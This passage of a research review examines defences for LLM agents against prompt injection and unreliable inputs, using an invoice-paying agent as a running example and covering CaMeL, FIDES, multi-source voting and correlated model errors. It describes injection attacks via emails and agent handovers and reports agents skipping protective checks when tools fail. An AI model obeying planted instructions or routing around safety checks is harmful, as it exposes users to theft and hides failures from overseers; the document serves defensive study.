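An event that never occurred in testing may still have a non-negligible probability. The taxiway network never answered "right" for the 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left. By the rule of three, that confusion could still occur in up to 0.14% of such images. Păsăreanu and colleagues left unobserved confusions like this out of their confidence calculation, so its results are somewhat optimistic.

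Testers need fewer test tasks if they plant faults instead of waiting for them. Suppose that one input in 1,000 has a particular fault, and that the system may fail because of it at most once in 100,000 tasks. The adoption rate then has to be at most one in 100. Running about 300 tasks with the fault planted in each, and seeing no failures, would establish that. Ordinary testing would take about 300,000 tasks. The method depends on testers knowing how often the fault occurs in real use and planting faults that resemble the real ones. It makes limits like "major" on the FAA's scale look testable for some tasks, but a limit of one in a billion remains untestable without the independent components that aircraft designers rely on.

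### Certifying one task at a time

Defenders of the aviation route respond by narrowing their claim. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. She proposes a separate risk assessment for each purpose that companies use a model for. Doshi and colleagues likewise argue that task-specific agents are more feasible to secure, because people can state precisely what they must not do.

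This answers many of the objections to the method. An agent that only pays invoices from known suppliers, in one currency and against a single approved order, has few inputs and few possible errors, and an ordinary company can afford a simulator for it. However, the approval covers only that task. It also lapses when the developer replaces the model, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

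Writing down the domain can also introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, notes that translating requirements from ordinary language into formal rules can change their meaning. For example, "known supplier" might mean a supplier with a record in the file, or one that the company has paid before. A thief with a newly created record satisfies only the first definition.

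The agent must also stay inside the domain. *OffTopicEval* (2025) assigns language models 21 specialised roles and tests whether they refuse requests outside the role and accept those within it. Bensalem and colleagues cite results in which leading models without a dedicated check missed 12% of plain out-of-domain requests and 71% of those that testers disguised. A company would be unwise to let the model alone decide whether an unusual invoice belongs to the certified task.

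Restricting the agent's tools sets a firmer boundary. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline's customer support agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code. Whatever a customer writes, the agent cannot open a web page because it has no tool for doing so.

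## Limiting what untrusted inputs can cause

An airline's support agent can work without a browser, but the invoice agent needs the payment tool to do its job. A less drastic restriction keeps the tool and controls which inputs may influence its use. For example, the supplier's email may affect whether the agent pays today, but not which account receives the money.

The argument for this approach is that nobody can enforce a quality threshold on a channel open to strangers. Deriving a threshold from the potential harm requires a stable fault rate, which a public mailbox doesn't have. Last year's share of fraudulent invoices depended on what thieves chose to send, and they will send more if the agent starts paying those invoices. Filters help less than their accuracy suggests, because attackers can keep trying at almost no expense. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each malicious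 email, a thief who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

### Biba's integrity model

Kenneth Biba's integrity model (1977) does not need a fault rate. It sorts data, users and programs into ordered levels of trust. A program may not read data from a level below its own, because that data could corrupt it, or write to a level above its own, because it could corrupt the data there. Low-trust data therefore cannot influence a high-trust operation. A looser variant, the low water-mark rule, lets a program read anything but lowers the program's level to that of the least trusted data it has read.

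Biba's rule is a minimum input requirement that specifies which origins are acceptable for each operation, rather than an acceptable error rate. For example, a payment system might require that the recipient's account number come from the bank record. Software can check this before every payment without a simulator or fraud statistics. The requirement sets the adoption rate for account numbers in emails to zero, even if every email is a forgery.

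### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to agents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and adds a check of the whole plan before the plan runs.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program. A planning model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short piece of code before any tool has returned output. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter runs the plan, makes the tool calls, and labels every value with its source and a list of who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies a rule to the arguments' labels and either allows or refuses the call.

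The labels are necessary because separating the models does not stop every attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan that reads a user's private notes and an outsider's email, has the quarantined model draft a reply, and sends it. An instruction in the email can make the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply, so the plan runs as written but leaks the notes. With labels, the draft counts as private because one of its inputs was private, and the interpreter blocks it from being sent. Trust labels carry over in the same way. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an address that the quarantined model extracts from an email remains untrusted.

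For the invoice agent, a suitable rule is one that Nikolaou and colleagues use as an example: never send money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Suppose the company labels its purchasing database and bank records as trusted, and all email as untrusted. The obvious plan takes the order number from the email, looks up that order and pays it. Under strict labelling, the rule would block this plan, because a value inherits the lowest trust of anything it depends on, and the sender chose which order the database returned. A plan that passes starts from the company's own records:

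1. The interpreter fetches the list of approved, unpaid orders from the purchasing database. The list is trusted.
2. It fetches the email, which is untrusted. The planning model never sees it.
3. For each order, the quarantined model answers yes or no: does this email bill for the same goods at the same quantity and price?
4. If the answer is yes, the interpreter looks up the account of the supplier named in the order. The account number is trusted.
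5. The interpreter checks the payment rule. The recipient comes from the bank record and the amount from the order, so it sends the $12,000.

The thief's account number never reaches the payment tool, because no line of the plan passes it there. If the email contains a hidden instruction, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only give a false answer. A false yes could make the company pay an approved sum to the account on file, perhaps before the chairs arrive. That loss is much smaller than what an attacker could cause by using the payment tool freely.

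### FIDES: hiding untrusted data from the planner

Many tasks can't be fully planned in advance because the next step depends on the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. FIDES controls what the model sees while it is planning.

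FIDES labels every value T for trusted or U for untrusted, and any value made from both is U. The conversation also has a label, which starts at T because it contains only the developer's and user's messages. When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool or query a quarantined model about the contents. It can also open the variable and read the text, but the whole conversation then becomes U, as under the low water-mark rule.

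Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the check before a tool call as a formula. Let ℓ be the label of the decision to call the tool and ℓᵢ the label of its argument number i. The tool's policy sets a minimum for each, π for the decision and πᵢ for the argument. The call goes ahead only if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i,

where ⊑ means "is at least as trusted as". A messaging tool might require T for the decision and the recipient, but accept U for the body of the message. A similar check for secrets lets a tool send data only to people who may already read it.

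Costa and colleagues allow a narrow exception for untrusted answers that carry very little information. If a plan depends on whether an email asks for a meeting, FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer only yes or no. That one-bit answer is too small to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. In the invoice plan, however, the same kind of answer could release $12,000, which is tolerable only because the account and amount are already fixed.

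### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

Researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. The original version, *AgentDojo* (2024), contains 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that testers plant the attacker's instructions where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After the run, a program checks the mailboxes and accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's goal or both.

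Costa and colleagues ran the benchmark with GPT-4o in 2025. After they excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that their policies permitted, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none against FIDES. Hiding untrusted data accounted for most of the reduction, since only 21 attacks succeeded when they switched the policy checks off. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because they labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. No attack could therefore arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted, whereas a company has to guess which fields attackers can reach.

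The defences also prevented many legitimate tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Environment | No defence | Label checks only | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, completion fell from 84% to 50%. It fell sharply in banking because many of the tasks there require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy blocks. Some of the other losses came from GPT-4o's errors with variable names, and a better model reduced them. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

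Later results follow the same pattern. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 97 tasks in 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tasks among teams of agents and tested five models, using CaMeL's separation of plan and data without any rules on tool arguments. The average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, although GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test even without CaMeL. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

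All the attacks that still succeeded used the handover between agents. In one demonstration, an agent read a database of job applicants that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent summarized the results in its request to a third agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the text lost its untrusted label when it passed from one to another. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded.

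### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, ask what must hold for an agent's actions to reflect its user's intent faithfully. They compare an agent to a compiler, which must preserve the meaning of a program when it translates the program into machine instructions. They propose four conditions:

- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
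- Data flow integrity: the values passed to tools respect restrictions based on their origin and secrecy.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant text in untrusted data does not change the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity: each tool does only what its description states.

They argue that these conditions are sufficient together because an agent is always either reasoning, constructing a tool call or executing one, and the conditions cover each way of corrupting those activities. In their assessment, CaMeL fully enforces instruction and data flow integrity but does not address the other two conditions. The gap in tool integrity matters where users install add-ons written by strangers. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted over 1,000 malicious add-ons in the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw.

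Judgment integrity is harder to enforce, because an agent often has to read untrusted text in order to judge it. Qu and colleagues define it with J(q, d), the agent's decision given a request q and data d. If an attacker adds text δ that would not change a correct reasoner's answer, the agent's decision must also stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

The yes-or-no question in the invoice plan is a judgment of this kind. An email that calls the payment "long overdue" should not affect the agent's judgment of whether the quantities match, but no label can guarantee that it won't. The condition also doesn't cover false evidence. A forged delivery note could mislead even an agent that reasons correctly, so an agent might meet all four conditions and still pay for chairs that never arrived.

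### Keeping checks in force when a tool fails

An attacker may be able to get past a check by making it unavailable. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks that require a protective step before a risky one, such as scanning a file before uploading it. They made some tools fail, planted no malicious text, and let the agents find their own way to finish.

The experiment covered seven models and 756 runs. When the faults targeted the protective step, agents went on to act without the protection in 41 of 249 completed runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the faults were random. In 39 of those 50 cases the agent still finished the task, so a user who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing. Agents also acted without the protection in 84 of 251 runs in which every tool worked.

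The invoice agent could make the same mistake if the bank record lookup timed out and the agent took the account number from the email instead. Working around the timeout would replace a visible failure with one that is hard to notice.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, attaches the security requirement to the risky action rather than to a particular sequence of tools. Whatever route the agent takes, software outside the model checks for valid evidence immediately before the action. For an upload, the evidence must cover the exact contents of the file and its destination. In a payment test, raising a fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the earlier approval, even though the new fee was within the permitted limit.

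In a second experiment of 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without enforcement. But blocking unsafe actions alone left many tasks unfinished. When the protective service was failing, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone, and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also provided guidance on meeting the outstanding obligations.

### Trusted sources that are wrong

The main objection to all these systems is that a source label records where a value came from, not whether it is right. The angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX were part of the aircraft, so a labelling scheme would almost certainly have marked their readings as trusted. If the furniture maker changed banks in March and nobody updated the bank record, the invoice agent will send $12,000 to the old account without breaking any rule. If a clerk has copied the thief's account number from an email into the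 bank record, that number now has a trusted label. The clerk has removed the warning, as the coordinating agent did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration.

Fixing the plan in advance can make accidental errors harder to catch. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones. The program that had requested the data was already written, so it continued with the substitute. An agent that read the reply before choosing its next step could have noticed the mismatch.

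Rules based on labels also exclude some correct values. When the supplier announces its new account by email, that email may be the only input with the correct account number, but the payment rule forbids the agent to use it. A rule that counts independent sources could at least count the email as one of them.

### Human approval and trusted anchors

Defenders of labels reply that the agent should ask a person about a refused value. They also argue that the drop in task completion makes labels seem more limiting than they are, since few companies would let an undefended agent make payments without approval anyway. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how many tasks an agent can complete before it has to ask someone.

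Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES. PRUDENTIA has the policies in advance and can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can endorse the list once instead of giving ten approvals. The table shows their AgentDojo results with GPT-5, again without attacks. They counted the approvals each agent would have needed and assumed that the user would grant them.

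| Agent | Tasks completed with no human help | Human interventions across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Fewer requests may also make each approval more reliable, because people who see too many start to approve them without looking. But a person who sees only the supplier's email knows no more about the new account than the agent does. Approval can catch a wrong value only if the person checks it against another source, for example by phoning the supplier on the number in the signed contract.

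The contract is a trusted anchor here, a record that the company assumes the attacker cannot alter. A list of accounts that staff have verified in advance is another. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson included a similar idea in an integrity model, in which outside data becomes trusted only by passing through a certified procedure. For the invoice agent, that procedure is the phone call, and a new account number should enter the bank record only with evidence that someone made the call.

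Anchors bring back the quality threshold, but apply it to data whose quality a company can measure. An auditor can check a random sample of 300 verified accounts, whereas nobody knows what share of next month's emails will be fraudulent. If all 300 are correct, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. However, anchors make the agent less autonomous. If 2% of invoices come with new bank details, a company that receives 1,000 invoices a month has to make about 20 phone calls, and those suppliers aren't paid until someone calls.

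## Requiring several independent sources

When a new account number arrives by email, a company could count the email as one piece of evidence, rather than ignore it as a rule based on source labels does, and let the agent pay once enough other sources give the same account. The input requirement then specifies how many sources the agent needs and how many must agree, for example at least two of three sources that no single party controls.

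Requiring several independent sources makes up for the main weakness of labels, because other sources can outvote a trusted record that is wrong. The company has to decide how many parties an attacker might corrupt at once, but it doesn't need to estimate how often thieves send forged invoices. The guarantee then holds whatever those corrupted parties write.

### Voting among faulty components

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) wrote that the only way they knew to build a reliable computer system, apart from using intrinsically reliable parts, was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. Important inputs also need redundant sources, such as several radars in a missile defence system. They showed how much harder the problem becomes when a faulty component can send different values to different processors.

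"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes generals camped around a city, some of them traitors, who communicate by messenger. Suppose a commander has two lieutenants. The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the commander or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first can't tell which. Three generals therefore can't cope with one traitor. Coping with k traitors takes at least 3k + 1 generals.

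Unforgeable signatures remove this obstacle because a lieutenant can no longer misreport a signed order. With them, 2k + 1 processors are enough to tolerate k faults, according to Lamport's note on Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980).

An agent that reads every source itself only needs the correct sources to outnumber the corrupted ones, because no messages are relayed. The stricter bound matters again when several agents report to one another and must all settle on the same value.

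### Reading each passage separately

A vote also requires that one source can't change how the agent reads the others. An ordinary agent reads all its sources as one text, so an instruction planted in one can change how it reads the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this in systems that answer questions from retrieved passages.

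1. The model answers the question from each passage in a separate call, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. An ordinary program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. The program discards the rare keywords, and the model writes a final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again.

In short-answer tests, the program kept a keyword only if it appeared in at least two of ten answers. If nine passages identify Everest as the highest mountain and an attacker's passage names Mount Fuji, "Fuji" appears in only one answer and the program drops it.

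Xiang and colleagues could then calculate the worst result any text in one of the ten passages could cause. For about 70% of multiple-choice questions, the answer stayed correct whatever the attacker wrote. For short-answer questions, the figure was 26% to 38%, depending on the dataset, model and method. The success rate of actual attacks fell from over 90% in some cases to 15% or less. The tests used small models and only 100 questions from each of these datasets. *PRA-RAG* (2026) extends this work by sampling groups of three passages and combining their numerical representations.

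The guarantee limits the number of corrupted passages, not the number of attackers. One attacker who posts the same false claim on three websites can supply three of the ten passages.

### Copies that look like confirmations

Sources often copy each other even when nobody is attacking. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample left out many of the matching articles. Of 150 matched pairs labelled in the study, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated.

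They also tested whether such copies persuade language models, presenting false claims about invented people either in one report or in three identical reports attributed to different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three, and phi4 accepted 21% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three, a difference that could be due to chance. It accepted none when a note explained that the reports were reprints of one story.

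Deployed systems have the same problem. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed the service's own check. A third cited several web addresses that traced back to the same original evidence.

Comparing the texts is not a reliable remedy. Metales and colleagues' similarity detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method can always distinguish copies from confirmations by content alone. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely answers to a question, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both answer yes. If the second report is a copy, the probability that yes is correct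 remains 0.70. If the reports are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.845.

The two reports can be word for word the same in both cases. A program that sees only the text must give the same probability in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. Counting sources therefore requires knowing where each one came from.

### Control domains

*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) bases its requirement on control domains and a corruption budget. A control domain is a set of sources that one party controls, so one compromise can corrupt them all. The guarantee holds as long as an attacker corrupts no more than k control domains, where k is the corruption budget.

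For each piece of evidence, Pandey and colleagues list the domains that could corrupt it on their own. They call this list D. They then look for the smallest set of domains, X, that includes at least one member of every list. Its size is the number of independent witnesses:

m = min { |X| : X ∩ D(i) ≠ ∅ for every piece of evidence i }

Mathematicians call X a minimum hitting set. Suppose three documents give the same account number for the furniture maker, and a clerk copied the number in the bank record from an earlier email.

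| Evidence | Domains that could corrupt it |
|---|---|
| Invoice email | Supplier's mailbox |
| Bank record | Supplier's mailbox, company's supplier file |
| Signed contract | Contract archive |

An attacker who controls both the mailbox and the archive can corrupt all three documents, but controlling any single domain is not enough, so m = 2. If the clerk had confirmed the number without relying on the mailbox, the bank record would have counted as a third independent source.

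Each domain also counts only once, however many documents it issues. When Pandey and colleagues counted original documents rather than domains, a single compromised domain could get a false value accepted by issuing two. They put all evidence of unknown origin into one shared domain, so missing origin information can make the agent refuse more often but can't inflate the number of independent sources.

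### When only one action fits the evidence

Before the agent reads any untrusted evidence, the company fixes which transaction it is settling, which sources count and how much it may pay. The model then reads each source separately, as in RobustRAG, and a program called the certifier decides whether the payment may go ahead.

An action is feasible if the corruption of at most k domains could explain all the evidence against it. Pandey and colleagues prove that a certifier that must never execute a wrong action may execute an action only if it is the only feasible one. If two actions are feasible, the evidence is consistent with either being right, so executing either could be wrong. If only one is feasible, it is right as long as at most k domains are corrupted. A certifier that acts whenever exactly one action is feasible therefore acts as often as any safe certifier can.

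The budget covers the whole action, so evidence about one field can break a tie in another. Suppose k = 1 and the email asks for $21,000 to account B. The bank record gives account A, while the purchase order and the warehouse's goods receipt each give $12,000, and all four documents belong to different domains. Each account has one source supporting it, so the two are tied. But $21,000 could be right only if two domains were corrupt, which exceeds the budget. The email must therefore be the one corrupted source, and the only feasible action is to pay $12,000 to account A. Pandey and colleagues' certifier checks each field separately, so it would withhold this payment.

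For a single field, the theorem reduces to a count. Suppose N sources in separate domains each give an account number. At most k are corrupted and the rest give the true number, so the true number has at least N − k votes. Any number with that many votes is feasible. A false number can get at most k votes, so it can never be feasible if

k < N − k, or N > 2k.

Three sources are therefore enough to certify the correct value when one is corrupted, five when two are corrupted, and seven when three are.

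A company can use fewer sources if it accepts the weaker guarantee that the agent will either be right or abstain. If every source must agree, a false number passes only when all N are corrupted, so k + 1 sources are enough. But an attacker who controls one source can then block every payment.

Suppose the invoice agent has three independent sources for the account: the email, the bank record and the contract. A second version adds a confirmation from the supplier's bank and an entry in a public register. The table shows the worst case, in which all corrupted sources name the thief's account.

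| Rule | 1 corrupted | 2 corrupted | 3 corrupted | 4 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 must agree | Withholds | Withholds | Pays thief | – |
| 2 of 3 (k = 1) | Pays supplier | Pays thief | Pays thief | – |
| All 5 must agree | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |
| 4 of 5 (k = 1) | Pays supplier | Withholds | Withholds | Pays thief |
| 3 of 5 (k = 2) | Pays supplier | Pays supplier | Pays thief | Pays thief |

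With three sources, the company can either still pay when one is corrupted or stay safe when two are, but not both. With five sources, requiring four votes achieves both. But the company can't learn from any voting rule how many domains a thief can corrupt, so its choice of k remains a judgment, much like Boeing's choice of a severity class for MCAS.

The derivation also assumes that every uncorrupted source gives the true value. A bank record that nobody has updated since the supplier changed banks counts against the corruption budget even though no attacker altered it. If the contract also predates the change, the same event has made both documents wrong, although they have different owners. They then outnumber a genuine email with the new account, and the agent pays the old account under the two-of-three rule.

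Many fields don't have enough sources for a vote. With only one source and a budget of at least one, any value is feasible, so the certifier needs a trusted anchor. Pandey and colleagues treat the supplier's account number as such a field, requiring it to match the supplier's name at the bank and appear on a list of accounts verified in advance. They check the amount against the approved order and use voting only for facts such as the supplier's identity. The company may therefore still have to make the phone call to verify the account number, which is the field a thief most wants to change.

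### How often several sources exist

Pandey and colleagues measured how many independent sources were available in two public datasets. The first covers 70,966 sanctioned people, companies and other entities, and the fact to be confirmed is that an authority has listed them. A national list that repeats a United Nations decision is not an independent source. As a first approximation, the researchers merged datasets from the same jurisdiction or body.

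| Independent domains | Counting every dataset | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| One | 62.5% | 74.6% |
| Two or more | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Three or more | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| Four or more | 14.5% | 11.7% |

Even the merged figures are upper limits, because authorities in different countries may rely on the same upstream information. At most about 15% of these entities have the three independent sources needed to certify a value even if one of them is corrupted.

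The second dataset contains 450 packages from npm, a public library of reusable software. Three sources could confirm which code a package came from: the npm registry's own entry, a signed record of how the package was built, and a statement in the code repository that names the package. About 16% of packages appeared to have all three. But GitHub's build service had produced every signed record, and GitHub also hosted the repositories. An attacker who compromised one repository could forge both the signed record and the statement, so no package had three independent sources. Of 300 packages from PyPI, the equivalent library for Python, 32% appeared to have all three sources, but again none had three that were independent.

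Two witnesses are still useful. When Pandey and colleagues simulated an attacker who changed the registry entry, the certifier detected the mismatch on every package that had a second witness and accepted no malicious source. It couldn't tell which witness was right, so it could only refuse.

### A test with live models

Pandey and colleagues also ran the system with five models, giving each 80 payments to make and five documents per payment. For 54 of the payments, one document contained a planted instruction meant to change the payee, account or amount. An unprotected agent read all five documents together and made the payment it inferred from them. The certifier instead required four of the five separate readings to agree.

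| Model | Followed the instruction when reading that document alone | Unsafe payments, unprotected | Unsafe payments, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 always followed the instruction when it read the corrupted document alone, but sometimes rejected the false value when it could also see the other four. Reading the documents separately therefore made the corrupted one more persuasive but limited it to one vote. The certifier almost always recovered the correct payment and withheld at most 4% of payments without an attack. A second run, which used three documents and required all of them to agree, also produced no unsafe payments. However, the certifier withheld payment when a document was corrupted, and withheld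 up to 12% of payments even without an attack.

By the rule of three, no failures in 54 attacks shows only that a model's failure rate is below about 6%. The theorem gives stronger assurance if its assumptions hold. They include that an attacker can't forge the origin of a document from an uncorrupted domain, and that every document is tied to the right transaction. When Pandey and colleagues removed that tie in a simulation, attackers could always use the amount from a different transaction.

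A further run compared the certifier with two other defences. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the certifier completed 98% of payments correctly and made no unsafe ones. Label-based gating, modelled on CaMeL and FIDES, also made no unsafe payments, but only because it refused to pay anything. A monitor with lists of approved suppliers and accounts completed 29% correctly, had an unsafe rate of 18%, and refused every legitimate new supplier.

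This comparison favours the certifier because Pandey and colleagues built the test around actions with several independent sources. All the documents were untrusted, so the gating rule had to refuse, but it would allow the plan that takes the account from a trusted bank record. Pandey and colleagues point out that AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL and FIDES, offers only one source per fact, so their own certifier would always abstain on it. They also reproduced the logic of the rival defences instead of running the full systems.

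The certifier refused more often in a simulation without language models, where an attacker who fully controlled one source adapted to each refusal. It made no unsafe payment in 2,000 simulated worlds. But it completed the correct payment under only one of six kinds of attack, a substituted supplier, and withheld payment under the other five.

### One model reading every source

The sources may be independent, but the same model reads all of them. If it misreads a particular invoice layout, it can extract the same wrong value from several correct documents, which then appear to agree on it. Pandey and colleagues treat the model as a shared control domain, and their guarantee applies only if the model reads uncorrupted documents correctly.

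To test this condition, they ran 150 payments with each of five models and with a mixed panel that assigned a different model to each document. Across each setup's 654 readings of uncorrupted documents, no two documents for the same payment produced the same wrong value. The only problem they report was a supplier's name in Cyrillic letters, which some models converted to Latin ones. Haiku did so inconsistently, so the certifier withheld 4% of payments. Claude Opus 4.8 converted the name more often but consistently, and caused no refusals.

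Bara found that repeated readings were much more dependent on each other in a harder task. A small model read short memos about invented companies and had to work out total revenue from a figure, a percentage and a growth rate. Its errors across repeated readings of the same memo had a correlation of 0.72. When a program treated 32 readings of one memo as independent, the ranges it calculated contained the true value only 26% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Copying an account number leaves less room for shared mistakes than calculating a total.

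Adding agents doesn't solve the problem if they share a source. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, give the example of five reviewers, three of whom must approve an action. If three of them read the same outdated data feed, one fault can be enough to authorise a wrong action. They prove that adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals never increases the number of faults needed to authorise a wrong action.

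### Different models, similar mistakes

Having different companies' models read the documents may not provide independent checks. Software engineers tried a similar approach decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a vote. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written versions failed together, which challenged the assumption that their failures were independent. Programs written by language models have the same weakness. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and no group of models was more reliable than the best single model.

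*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. On another set, answered by 349 models, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the analysis controlled for developer.

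Later results with stronger models are similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On the main benchmark, each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By one standard statistical measure, the three provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five weaker models, each given two different prompts, provided as much as 3.5 independent judges.

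Two other studies suggest how much this depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

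*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), by contrast, found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, while a group of other models had correlations of about 0.90. But in the forecasting study, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. Two models that are independent on one set of tasks may not be on another, so a company would have to measure their shared errors on its own invoices.

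Most of these experiments tested models' knowledge or judgment, not how well they copy a number from a page, so the experiments don't refute Pandey and colleagues' result for simple documents. But they show that three models shouldn't count as three sources when they agree from memory or after reading the same web page.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the value of a second model with that of a second source in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*. Agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing access rights, often based on outdated information. Two checks had to approve each action. The table shows the share of 849 unsafe proposals that passed both.

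| | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Checking proposals against an independent source helped far more than checking them with a different model. The advantage shrank when every source was outdated, and 41.4% of unsafe proposals then passed even when the check used both. The checking models were small, at about four billion parameters each, and often approved unsafe proposals even with current data.

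A second source didn't help in a separate test on questions about financial tables. One checking model rejected every answer, and the other approved 17% of unsafe answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. An independent source helps little if the checking model can't interpret it.

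## Training agents to cope with bad inputs

If the result depends on how well a model interprets its sources, a developer can try to improve the model. The requirement then applies to the agent, which must weigh, check and sometimes discount what it reads. A developer who can't make the information itself more reliable can still reduce how often the agent adopts errors from it.

### The case for relying on judgment

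The other three approaches each need something that a company often lacks: a stable fault rate, a source it can trust, or several independent sources. Suppliers will still change banks without notice, and thieves will still send fraudulent invoices. Accounts clerks have always handled such documents without a threshold for their quality. When an email gives a new account number, a good clerk checks it before paying. The clerk might notice that the sender's address has changed by one letter, or that the supplier has never before asked for payment within the hour, and then phone the supplier. No list of rules anticipates every such clue, so a company should want an agent that can reason about evidence at least as well as the clerk.

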